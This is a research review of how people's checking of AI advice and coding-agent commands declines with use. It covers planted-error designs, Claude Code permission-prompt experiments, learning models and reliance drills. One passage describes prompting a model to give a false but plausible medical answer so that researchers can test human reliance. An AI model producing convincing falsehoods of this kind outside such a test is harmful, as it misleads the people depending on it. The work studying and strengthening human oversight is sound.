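The number needed depends on the size of the fall. The example here is a fall from 17% caught to 5%, which is what Anthropic found among people reviewing an AI agent's commands. A standard approximation for the number of planted errors in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares caught early and late. The two constants give a 5% risk of seeing a change where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 17% to 5%:

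n = 7.84 × (0.1411 + 0.0475) / 0.0144 ≈ 103

An organisation would thus need about 103 planted errors early and 103 late.

| Share caught early | Share caught late | Planted errors per period |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5% | 103 |
| 17% | 10% | 370 |
| 80% | 68% | 206 |
| 80% | 40% | 20 |

Waiting for real errors instead would take far longer. At an error rate of 2%, someone would have to reread about 5,150 summaries to find 103 errors. At ten minutes per summary, that is about 858 hours of work for each period.

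A workable design might use 120 workers who each receive ten summaries a day. Each worker gets one planted error in the first two weeks and another in weeks nine and ten, both at random times. The researchers also randomize which errors come early and which come late, and they keep the AI system the same throughout. This gives 120 planted errors per period, slightly more than the formula requires. Each worker sees 500 summaries over the ten weeks, with about ten real errors, so two more make little difference to what the worker learns.

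A team of 20 would need six planted errors per worker per fortnight to reach the same total. That would raise the error rate in those weeks from 2% to about 8%, and catching these errors could persuade people to keep checking, which would hide the decline being measured. Several errors given to one person also provide less information than the same number spread over several people, because some workers catch nearly everything and others nearly nothing. If results from the same worker have a correlation of 0.2, planting three errors per worker requires 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 times as many errors in total, or about 145 per period.

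Someone has to remove the errors that workers miss before anyone acts on the summaries. They should not tell the worker, since the news would itself be a lesson. (An organisation that uses planted errors to train people would do the opposite.)

Recording whether workers open the source helps to explain a fall in catches. In this made-up example, the catches fall by the same amount for two different reasons:

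| | Early | Late, if people check less often | Late, if their checks get weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Source opened | 26 | 8 | 26 |
| Error caught | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Caught when source opened | 77% | 75% | 23% |

The learning models most directly predict the pattern in the third column. The last column could mean that people still open the contract out of duty but only glance at it. Eight opened sources are too few for a reliable percentage, but the log also covers the 12,000 ordinary summaries per fortnight, so it would show precisely whether people open sources less often.

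### Experiments with simulated cockpits

Psychologists began measuring how well people supervise machines long before chatbots. Pilots had worried that automation was making them "complacent", and a research group at the Catholic University of America tested this in a simple flight simulation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave an early account of the work in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published it in a journal.

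In the experiment, 24 adults steered a target with a joystick and managed fuel while an automated system monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in each ten-minute block. The system corrected most of the malfunctions, and the person had to notice and correct the rest. For half the participants, the system corrected the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9.

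The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, people with the variable system detected more than 80% of its failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they practised without automation, so the constant system seems to have lowered performance early on and kept it low. When the automation shut down completely for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

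This experiment resembles AI advice in some ways. Unnoticed malfunctions went away after ten seconds, so people who missed one had little reason to learn from it. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. This suggests that participants with several tasks had been attending to the others, as the opportunity-cost account of effort would predict. The instructions encouraged this by telling participants to focus on steering and fuel.

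Another result fits the learning models less well. Within the constant group, people whose system missed nearly half of the malfunctions did not differ significantly from those whose system missed one in eight. If people learned the value of watching from how often it revealed a malfunction the system had missed, those with the worse system should have watched more. However, six people at each level were too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

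Failures were common even with the better system. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, studied rarer failures by giving each person only one to detect, either early or late in the session. People who had other tasks to do missed it more often than people who only had to monitor, and they were more likely to miss it if it came late.

Detecting a failed gauge takes vigilance, but participants in those experiments didn't have to decide whether to verify advice. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) came closer to testing that decision. Its 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The experimenters measured how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis was opened. Participants generally opened too little. When the aid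 eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked the least. But people could check too little and still avoid the error, so counting errors and measuring how much people check can't substitute for each other.

### One dangerous command per tester

Coding agents provide some of the best recent evidence because they have asked users for permission so often. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could read and consider each request or simply approve it. On the Pro, Max and Team plans, an automated check has since replaced user approval by default.

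Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it had no harmful effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

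This is the planted-error method on a large scale. Each person saw only one planted error, so nobody could learn from earlier ones, and the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. The article doesn't describe how the experimenters chose when the dangerous command would appear. If they chose by time rather than by number of prompts, testers who approved everything quickly would have got through more prompts by then and would make up more of the late group. The catch rate would then fall even if no individual became less careful.

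The 12-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The article doesn't give the group sizes, but if every tester was in either the early or the late group, the overall average implies that the late group had about 300 people. A 12-point difference would then be far too large to attribute to chance.

About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had learned little from it about whether reading prompts was worthwhile. This high initial approval rate is at least as striking as the later decline in checking. Testers may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, or they may have read the command without seeing the danger. A record of how long each prompt stayed on the screen would help distinguish these explanations.

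Catch rates for the first few prompts would also help to compare the learning models. In Roth, Wänke and Erev's "Check or Continue" experiment, most of the decline in checking came within three trials, as expected if people rely on small samples. Gradual learning would produce a slower decline over dozens of prompts. Either model could explain a fall in catch rates from 17% early on to 5% after the fiftieth prompt, and so could fatigue.

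Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people check, because perfect reviewers would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands deserved a refusal. Comparing the two rates is more informative, since people evidently don't approve everything an agent shows them. They may have learned that reading a plan usually leads to an improvement while reading a command seldom does. The Learned Value of Control model predicts this selectivity. But users also judge whether a plan matches what they want, so many of the rejections may reflect a preference or a change of mind rather than an error they found.

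A few months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had reported a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. The rise to 97% doesn't necessarily mean that people checked less, because the figures don't track the same users and the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

Approval rates also leave out commands that users have allowed to run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. People who turn off the prompts have stopped checking individual commands before they run, but they aren't counted in the 97% figure.

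Anthropic published the experiment to support replacing these prompts with automated review, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Approving a command also differs from taking advice, because the user doesn't have to believe anything to permit an action. The user usually has no original document to compare the command with, whereas the office worker can check the summary against the contract and will have to answer for the summary.

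### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses other Claude Code records, covering months of ordinary work, to compare users by how many sessions they have completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

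Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, which complicates what would otherwise look like the predicted decline. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people check the agent, from approving every step, when they seldom need to interrupt, to letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

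The interpretation is plausible, but an interruption isn't necessarily a check. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. If the 32% share was the same for new and experienced users, interruptions to correct or inform the agent rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. That increase is small compared with the 20-point rise in automatic approval.

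Both trends have other possible explanations. At the time, new users started with settings that required approval for every action, so part of the rise may only reflect people finding the settings they preferred. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

The comparison may also confuse the effect of experience with differences between heavy users and other people. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who completed 750 sessions had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning. Anthropic can link a user's sessions, so it could check how often the people who reached 750 sessions used automatic approval in their first 50. If they already used it in 40% of those early sessions, experience would not explain the difference.

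The number of corrections alone is a poor guide to how closely people check. Between August and December 2025, average human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have been watching less closely, but they also had less to correct.

Giving up step-by-step approval is also easier in programming than in many other jobs, because a programmer can run the finished code to see whether it works, which an office worker can't do with a contract summary. Anthropic therefore expects the shift away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or to look different, where verifying a result takes the same expertise as producing it.

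### Following the same people over weeks

The best evidence of a decline would come from observing the same people repeatedly, but few studies do so. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place in single sessions, so it can't show whether an effect lasts. The longer studies it describes mostly concern trust and reliance. In one, experts came to trust an AI system even though they recognised its imperfections.

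*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes a month-long study that recorded something close to checking. People discussed possible misinformation with an AI system, and the researchers classified what the participants said.

| Share of conversational behaviour | Start | Week 2 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the AI | 12.8% | 17.7% | 15.6% |
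| Independent thinking | 6.3% | 7.4% | 7.2% |

Agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over the month. The paper describes questioning as declining, but it was higher at the end of the month than at the start, and independent thinking didn't change significantly. Growing agreement could be sensible if the AI was usually right. Questioning a chatbot is also a weak form of checking, because the answers come from the system being checked.

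People can also check more when errors become visible. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) had people answer questions about videos over three rounds, with an AI assistant that was helpful in the first and misleading in the second. The experimenters could see whether someone asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video, which is almost exactly a check as defined here. From the first round to the second, this sequence rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos, but only from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones, where finding the answer takes more effort.

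Even so, most people didn't check a misleading assistant, and reliance on it grew over the experiment. The share of participants who turned to the AI rose by 15% for short videos and 17% for long ones. Some people were learning to check the AI while others were learning to skip the video. Researchers who measured only AI use would therefore conclude that people had become less careful, while those who counted only checks would conclude the opposite.

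Studies of people's opinions can't show whether checking declines with use. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions with a chatbot, and they rated it as more competent and useful each time, whichever version they were using. They probably also came to see it as more reliable, which in most of the models would reduce checking, but the ratings don't measure checking itself.

Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025) report the third wave of a survey in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*. The study is called longitudinal in its full title, but it did not follow the same people across waves. For the third wave, they recruited a convenience sample of 23 people on one campus. Comparing the first two waves, they describe more sophisticated verification overall, though some participants had settled into checking too little. The samples were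 small and they ran no statistical tests, so either impression could be due to who happened to take part.

No published study appears to count how often the same clinicians check AI advice over weeks or months. The nearest evidence is a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues, cited by Hugie and colleagues, that compares three hospital departments where radiologists received AI recommendations without explanations. In one department, the radiologists investigated the recommendations and related them to their own reading of the images. This took considerable effort, and their daily work already stretched them. In the other two, the radiologists didn't investigate the recommendations and left them out of their final decisions. A measure that treats every unchecked recommendation as accepted would therefore have misclassified those two departments.

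## Ruling out other reasons for a decline in checking

Suppose an organisation has planted errors, kept logs, and found that office workers check less in week ten than in week one. They may have learned from experience that a check is seldom worth the time it takes. They may also have concluded, perhaps correctly, that the AI system is reliable. They may be tired, or have become too ready to say that nothing is wrong. The system may have improved, or the most careful workers may have stopped using it. The remedy depends on the cause, since rest helps tired people but not those who have learned that checking is seldom worth the time.

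### Trusting the AI more

The most serious alternative explanation is that users come to see the AI as more reliable. Someone who has seen a hundred correct summaries has good reason to expect the next one to be correct and to skip checking it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a rational user who accepts the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds the user's own chance minus an allowance for the effort of working the answer out. Accepting can therefore be sensible even when the user would have been slightly more accurate than the AI. The model covers single decisions, so it explains a decline in checking only if the user's opinion of the AI improves over time.

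Trattner's Verification Learning Theory describes how that opinion changes and what it does to checking. Perceived reliability follows the formula used earlier for the office worker, which averages the reliability people have been told about with the share of the AI's verdicts they have seen to be right. The probability of a check is then:

q = T + (1 − T) · h(perceived reliability, self-confidence, effort)

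T is 1 if nobody can do the task without a check, and 0 if people can just copy the AI's answer. The function h lies between 0 and 1. It rises with people's confidence in their own judgement and falls as the AI seems more reliable or as the check takes more effort.

Together, the two formulas are enough to produce a decline in checking. Suppose people are told that an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, when in fact it never makes a mistake. After 24 correct verdicts, someone who gives that statement the weight of ten verdicts believes the error rate is 2.9%. Someone who gives it the weight of 30 believes it is 5.6%. Both will check less than they did at the start, although neither has learned anything about whether checking is worth the effort.

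Trattner simulated people who judged 24 claims in three weekly sessions, using 1,000 different sets of parameter values. When they could copy the answer, they checked 16% of claims with an assistant said to be always right, 40% with one said to make errors that made none, and 57% with one that made errors at the stated rate. Being told that the assistant made errors therefore raised checking by 24 percentage points on its own. These simulated figures depend partly on the parameter values Trattner chose. Trattner also excludes everyday use in which errors go unnoticed, which is the office worker's situation. Even so, the simulations show that belief about an assistant's errors could change how often people check by enough to hide a change in the learned value of checking, or to be mistaken for one.

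### Telling belief from learned value

Under both explanations, a check that finds nothing wrong makes people more likely to accept the AI's advice, because the AI was right again and the minute spent checking brought no benefit. Some rarer experiences have opposite effects under the two explanations.

Suppose a worker compares a summary with the contract, overlooks a wrong date, and hears about it from the legal department a week later. The AI now seems less reliable, so in Trattner's model the worker should check more. But the check took a minute and prevented nothing, so in the Learned Value of Control (LVOC) model the value of checking should fall. If an outside audit instead finds that all of last month's summaries were correct, the worker's opinion of the AI improves, but the learned value of checking stays the same because the worker has done no new checking.

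A simpler approach is to ask people how many of the next hundred summaries will contain an error that matters, and then tell them the true figure. In the worked example, the true rate is 2%, and checking is worth the effort when the rate is above 1.25%. A worker who guessed 0.5% and stopped checking was acting sensibly on a false belief, and should start checking again once told the true rate. A worker who guessed 2%, knows how much harm an error does and still doesn't check is much better evidence that people have learned to place a low value on checking.

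Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue for a similar distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. They object that this definition mixes up forming a correct belief about the AI with making the best choice given that belief. They instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They then measure separately what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely and what they lose by following it on the wrong occasions.

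They also point out that people who seem to choose badly may just value the outcomes differently from the researcher. A worker who finds checking very unpleasant may be right to skip it. Researchers can put a price on that unpleasantness with the method in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They offer people a choice between a demanding way of working for a fixed sum and an easier way for less, then adjust the smaller sum after each choice until people have no preference. The difference between the two sums is what avoiding the effort is worth to them. If a worker's price for avoiding a check is the same in week ten as in week one, a growing dislike of checking can't explain the decline.

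### How quickly beliefs change

Asking people for their beliefs is useful only if their answers are related to what they do. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 240 people and 7,200 trials. Each participant did ten trials of correcting grammar, ten of planning trips and ten of answering questions about pictures. On every trial they chose to answer themselves or let a simulated AI answer, then saw the correct answer. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials.

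When people's estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they let it answer were 17% to 20% higher. Among people with the same opinion of the AI, those who were more confident in their own ability let it answer less often.

The experimenters compared each change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule would prescribe. To set each person's benchmark, they asked at the start of a task how a single right or wrong answer would change that person's opinion. People's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark. In the earlier example, the office worker wrongly concluded after 30 uneventful acceptances that checking was no longer worthwhile. With steps half as large, reaching that conclusion would take nearly 80. A steep fall in checking over the first few summaries would therefore be hard to attribute to a change in belief,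 unless the worker began with almost no opinion of the AI.

Opinions of the AI also carried over between tasks. People whose opinion was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion about three points higher, although the tasks had little in common. This makes it harder to test whether learning transfers. If a worker stops checking contract summaries and then checks report summaries less too, the worker may have applied the lesson about checking to reports, or may just have a better opinion of the AI in general. Researchers need to ask workers how good they think the AI is at each kind of summary.

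The experiment can't show what happens when errors stay hidden, because participants saw the correct answer after every trial. They also had no option to check the AI's answer and could only choose between it and their own.

### Tiredness and practice

*PA-User* (2026), a simulated user of AI-generated content, includes a simple model of tiredness. The user has an effort budget between 0 and 1. Each check uses part of it, and harder checks use more. The budget recovers by a fixed amount at the end of each session, and the user can't make a check that needs more effort than is left.

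Suppose each check uses 0.05 of the budget and the user regains 0.4 overnight. A user who uses the whole budget every day can make 20 checks on the first day but only eight each day after. The drop looks like rapid learning followed by a stable habit, and a night's sleep doesn't reverse it. A test for tiredness therefore needs a longer break, such as a week's holiday. If tiredness caused the decline, workers should check much more when they return, then less again as the day goes on. Workers who have learned that checking is seldom worth the effort should check about as much as before the break, since nothing has happened to change their minds.

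Practice can also look like declining effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people became faster, and possibly more accurate, as they went on. A worker who knows where suppliers put their delivery dates can find one in 20 seconds instead of a minute. If time spent on the sources falls but the share of planted errors caught doesn't, the worker has probably become better at checking.

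### Too ready to say that nothing is wrong

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this *low-prevalence effect* with a task resembling airport baggage screening, in which people searched cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. One likely reason is that people who seldom find a target need stronger evidence before they report one. Similarly, an office worker who notices an odd date in a summary may assume that the contract supports it, because the summaries are nearly always right.

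Such a worker still opens the contract and reads it. What has changed is how much evidence it takes to report an error. Signal detection theory, the standard method for separating the two, also counts false alarms, meaning correct summaries that the worker reports as wrong:

sensitivity = z(share of errors reported) − z(share of correct summaries reported)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose workers at first report errors in 80% of the wrong summaries they check and 10% of the correct ones (false alarms), which gives a sensitivity of z(80%) − z(10%) = 2.1. Later they report errors in only 60% of the wrong ones. If they have only become more reluctant to report errors, sensitivity stays at 2.1 and false alarms fall to 3%. If they are reading less carefully, sensitivity falls, for example to 1.5 if false alarms stay at 10%.

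In Trattner's simulations, when simulated people became more inclined to reject claims or withhold judgement, without learning anything, their accuracy fell by 9.8 points on claims they should have accepted and rose by 4.3 points on each of the other two kinds. The changes were almost equal for kinds of claims they had practised and kinds they hadn't. A general readiness to say "nothing wrong" should likewise affect all kinds of summary, while a learned value of checking can differ between contracts and reports.

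The separation isn't perfect, because people searching images also give up sooner when targets are rare, which saves effort. Part of the low-prevalence effect may therefore come from learning that longer searches are seldom worth the effort. False alarms alone can't identify that part, but logs of opened sources and reading time can help.

### Better systems and missing users

AI systems often change during a study. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, researchers who followed more than 200 students for three months chose chess partly for this reason. One of them, Hamsa Bastani, said that long-term effects can't be studied with ChatGPT because "the models themselves keep changing".

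People may be right to check a system less when it improves. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024 with GPT-4o and later estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With the newer model, the best division of labour would still give people some statements to judge, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI judge every statement. An organisation can test whether improvement explains a decline in checking by keeping a randomly chosen part of its staff on the old version. If checking falls just as much among them, the new version isn't the cause.

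The average rate of checking can also fall without anyone checking less often. Suppose 40 workers check 80% of summaries and 60 check 10%, for an average of 38%. If half of the careful workers go back to reading the contracts themselves, the average among those still using the AI drops to 27.5%. The hot stove effect suggests that people who have had a bad experience with the AI may be especially likely to stop using it. Comparisons between new and experienced users of coding agents have the same problem.

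Some people stop using AI advice only temporarily. In *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, Mayer (2026) let people turn an AI assistant's unrequested advice off and on while they made decisions. Advice that seemed irrelevant could prompt them to turn it off, and they were slow to turn it back on even when it would clearly have helped. A study that counts only decisions made with AI advice would omit these people once they stopped relying on it. Researchers should compare each person with their own earlier record and keep tracking those who stop using the tool.

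### The tests side by side

| Explanation for the decline | Test | Result if the explanation is right | Result if checking has a low learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher perceived reliability | Tell people the true error rate | People who had underestimated it check more | Checking stays low, even among people who knew the rate |
| Tiredness | Give people a week off | Checking returns, then falls during the day | Checking stays low |
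| Practice | Plant errors and time the checks | Time falls but catches don't | Both fall |
| Readiness to say "nothing wrong" | Count false alarms and opened sources | False alarms fall with catches, and people open as many sources as before | People open fewer sources |
| Better AI | Keep some people on the old version | Only users of the new version check less | Both groups check less |
| Careful users leaving | Compare people with their own earlier record | Nobody checks less than before | The same people check less |

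Several explanations can be right at once, so a test that supports one doesn't rule out the others. If checking recovers halfway after a holiday, tiredness may account for half of the decline and learning for the rest.

### Less effort without more acceptance

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows that giving less thought to AI advice and accepting more of it don't always go together. In its first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. They saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could look things up, and earned more for accurate answers.

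When the AI was certain that a statement was true, people spent about 40% less time on it than when the AI was undecided. But they gave the AI's opinion too little weight. When it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often by following it. Overall they were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the mistake mainly to overconfidence, because people relied too heavily on what they had found or thought themselves, while their response to the AI's estimate was about right.

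In this experiment, less effort went together with too little reliance on the AI. A worker who stops comparing summaries with contracts might similarly start correcting them from memory. People can also save effort without a long history of checks that didn't help, since they adjusted their effort from one statement to the next according to how certain the AI was. Part of the 40% may reflect easier statements, because people did slightly better on the statements the AI was sure about even when they couldn't see its estimate. In the second stage, showing people the estimates reduced effort by 9% to 11% on average, depending on the measure.

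Other experiments also find no general drift in how people use AI advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI, participants missed 3.7% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, while the AI misled them on 1.5%. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, people who repeatedly received AI recommendations, without hearing which were right, showed no learning on average. Exposure alone evidently didn't change how they used the advice. But those participants had no way to check it, so they couldn't learn whether checking was worthwhile.

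### The models that researchers have fitted

No published study appears to have fitted the LVOC model, or any other model of how people learn to exert mental effort, to data on AI advice. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, come closest. They had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI had correctly said which colour of dots was most numerous in a short animation. People saw how confident the AI was and, after each judgement, whether they had been right. The model has two adjustable quantities, general trust in the AI and sensitivity to its confidence:

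log-odds of perceived accuracy = trust + sensitivity × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. A Rescorla-Wagner rule adjusts both quantities after every trial. The model's predictions matched 75% of people's judgements.

People quickly learned to judge an overconfident AI's answers, and their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. They had more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% of people were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 trials.

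The learning rule is similar to the others in this account, but people are learning something different. In Li and Steyvers's model, the prediction error is the difference between the AI's actual and expected performance, while in the LVOC model it is the difference between what people gained from an effort and what they expected to gain. Li and Steyvers's participants couldn't learn the value of checking because the animations contained equal numbers of dots in each colour, which left nothing to check. A button that revealed the right answer for a small fee would let researchers fit both kinds of model to the same choices.

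Such a comparison should also allow for people who simply like to follow advice. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes in human advice-taking* does this for a card game in which a teacher gives advice. Its model separates the learned value of following the teacher from a tendency to follow that stays fixed whatever happens. A worker with a strong fixed tendency would accept nearly everything from the first day, so their rate of checking would be low but would not decline. A researcher using a model without such a term could mistake this constant habit for learning.

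Mayer also built a cognitive model of when people switch AI advice off and on, but it covers whether people want advice at all, not whether they check it.

### A decisive experiment

The best test would hold everything about the AI constant and vary only whether people find out about the errors they accept. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment that comes close. Half of the 450 participants got a cash bonus and immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of faulty AI advice, compared with 20% without the bonus and feedback. Because the same people received both, we can't tell how much the feedback contributed.

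In a cleaner version of the experiment, participants would receive AI summaries and either forward each one or check it first. They would all know that the AI is wrong 10% of the time. They would lose 1 point for each check, which would catch 80% of errors, and 20 points for each uncaught error. Checking would therefore save every participant, on average, 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 0.6 points per summary.

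A random half of the participants learn about every uncaught error immediately and see the loss it caused. The other half lose the same number of points, and know that they will, but the loss comes off their final payment and they never find out which summaries caused it. If catching an error brings no satisfaction of its own, the experienced advantage of checking is 0.6 points in the first group and −1 in the second. The LVOC model predicts that the second group will come to check less.

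Seeing errors come to light also makes an AI seem less reliable, even to people who know its error rate. To counteract this, everyone should see the same true count of the AI's errors after every 50 summaries and then estimate how many of the next 50 will be wrong. If the groups check at different rates but give the same estimates, perceived reliability can't easily explain the difference. Equalising beliefs this way is better than correcting for them statistically afterwards. Trattner also warns that, even after random assignment, something unmeasured, such as attention, may affect both how much people check and what they learn.

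If the share of summaries checked varies between people with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a study would need about 141 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Showing that beliefs are practically equal may require more people. A test that Trattner proposes would need about 530 people per condition to rule out a difference of more than two points in accuracy.

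Everyone returns a week later for a session in which no errors are revealed. Tiredness would have worn off in both groups by then, so it can't explain any remaining gap in checking. If people have partly forgotten what they learned, the gap should shrink.

That session could also test transfer. If the first session contained only contracts from a few suppliers, the second could add contracts from new suppliers and some reports. If people have learned the value of checking from the features of the documents, the gap between the groups should be wider for the new contracts than for the reports. The difference may be small. Held and colleagues found only a slight effect when they rewarded people for effort on words that never repeated, and Bustamante and colleagues found that some learning spreads to everything.

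Testing each person under both conditions would give a result that is harder to explain away. The AI would be equally reliable on contracts and reports, and participants would know this, but they would find out only about its errors in contracts. If they then checked new contracts more often than new reports, the difference couldn't be due to tiredness, a better AI or the loss of careful participants, because the same people would judge both kinds of document in the same session. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy on each kind would show whether beliefs about its accuracy could still explain the difference.

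If the two groups check equally often throughout, that would be evidence against the explanation based on learned value, at least for errors that people accept. Checking might still decline in both groups, but the cause would have to be something they share, such as tiredness, practice or the effort of checking.

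## Changing feedback so that useful checks visibly pay

An organisation whose staff check less than they used to should first work out whether they ought to check more. The better system in the earlier example gets only one summary in 200 wrong, so persuading staff to check more would waste their time.

Even where checking is worthwhile, a remedy that gets people to check more is useful only if it takes less time than the extra checking saves. At an error rate of 2%, getting a worker who checks a tenth of 1,000 summaries to check them all saves about 540 minutes, or about half a minute per summary. A form that took 40 seconds to fill in for each summary would take more time than it could save.

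Sometimes the best remedy is to take people out of the decision. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins discusses recruiters who would have been right 85% of the time if they had left an algorithm's predictions alone. Collins argues that employers should remove people from such simple predictions instead of trying to make them pay attention. The office worker is in a better position than the recruiters because the contract shows whether the summary is right.

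If checking is worthwhile, the organisation can try to change what workers experience. It can make checks easier, but in Roth, Wänke and Erev's experiment this had much less effect than a bonus of the same average value. The other options are to trace errors, plant them, reward people for catching them, or tell people how common they are.

### Tracing errors to the person who accepted them

Tracing raises the surfacing rate, s. Some of the best evidence that traced consequences change behaviour comes from traffic enforcement. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used speed-camera records that followed more than a million cars over several years. After drivers received a speeding ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and re-offending fell by 70%, and higher fines added little. This suggests that a reliable, mild notice that a worker accepted an AI error could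 work as well as a severe one. But a worker who forwards a wrong summary doesn't know it is wrong, whereas drivers can see their own speed.

Tracing can't reveal errors that nobody notices. If colleagues notice only three errors in ten, perfect tracing raises s to 0.3, less than half of the 0.625 needed to make checking look worthwhile. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.625 by searching for errors would require rereading 53% of all accepted summaries. At ten minutes per rereading, that averages 5.3 minutes per accepted summary, while accepting a summary unchecked loses two minutes on average.

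Real errors are also too rare to have much influence on someone who relies on small samples, even if every one of them surfaced.

An accepted error doesn't by itself show that a check would have helped, so the notice should quote the clause that the summary got wrong and show how quickly a check would have found the error. It shouldn't read like a reprimand, because colleagues may stop reporting errors if reports get people into trouble, and s would then fall.

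*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes organisational obstacles. The person who accepts an output, the developer who watches for trends and the compliance officer who reads complaints may work in different parts of an organisation, so they have to tell each other about errors. Productivity targets can also reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A worker whose manager counts how many summaries they forward has a reason to skip checks, however many notices they receive.

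### Planting errors

An organisation that plants errors in AI advice knows where they are, so it can show workers all the ones they miss without having to search for them. Workers who check will also find errors more often, even if the AI itself is rarely wrong.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a procedure for this. In a *reliance drill*, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's advice worse to find out whether people follow it when they would have done better alone. The organisation:

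1. decides what kind of mistake to introduce
2. assesses the risks
3. runs the drill
4. looks for any harm it caused
5. helps people who relied on the AI too much, starting with a simple warning and moving on to a course if necessary

Someone can make the advice misleading by editing it by hand or by instructing the AI to mislead. Hunter and colleagues told a small OpenAI model to give a false but convincing answer to a medical exam question that it usually answered correctly. The model attributed an abnormal heart sound to the wrong heart defect and gave a plausible reason.

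In the main example, an AI system that drafts doctors' emails to patients would insert a small but important medical error in perhaps one email in a thousand, and the software would stop the doctor from sending that email. At that rate, drills could measure checking across a large hospital but would teach individuals very little, because a worker who handles ten summaries a day would encounter one planted error every 20 weeks.

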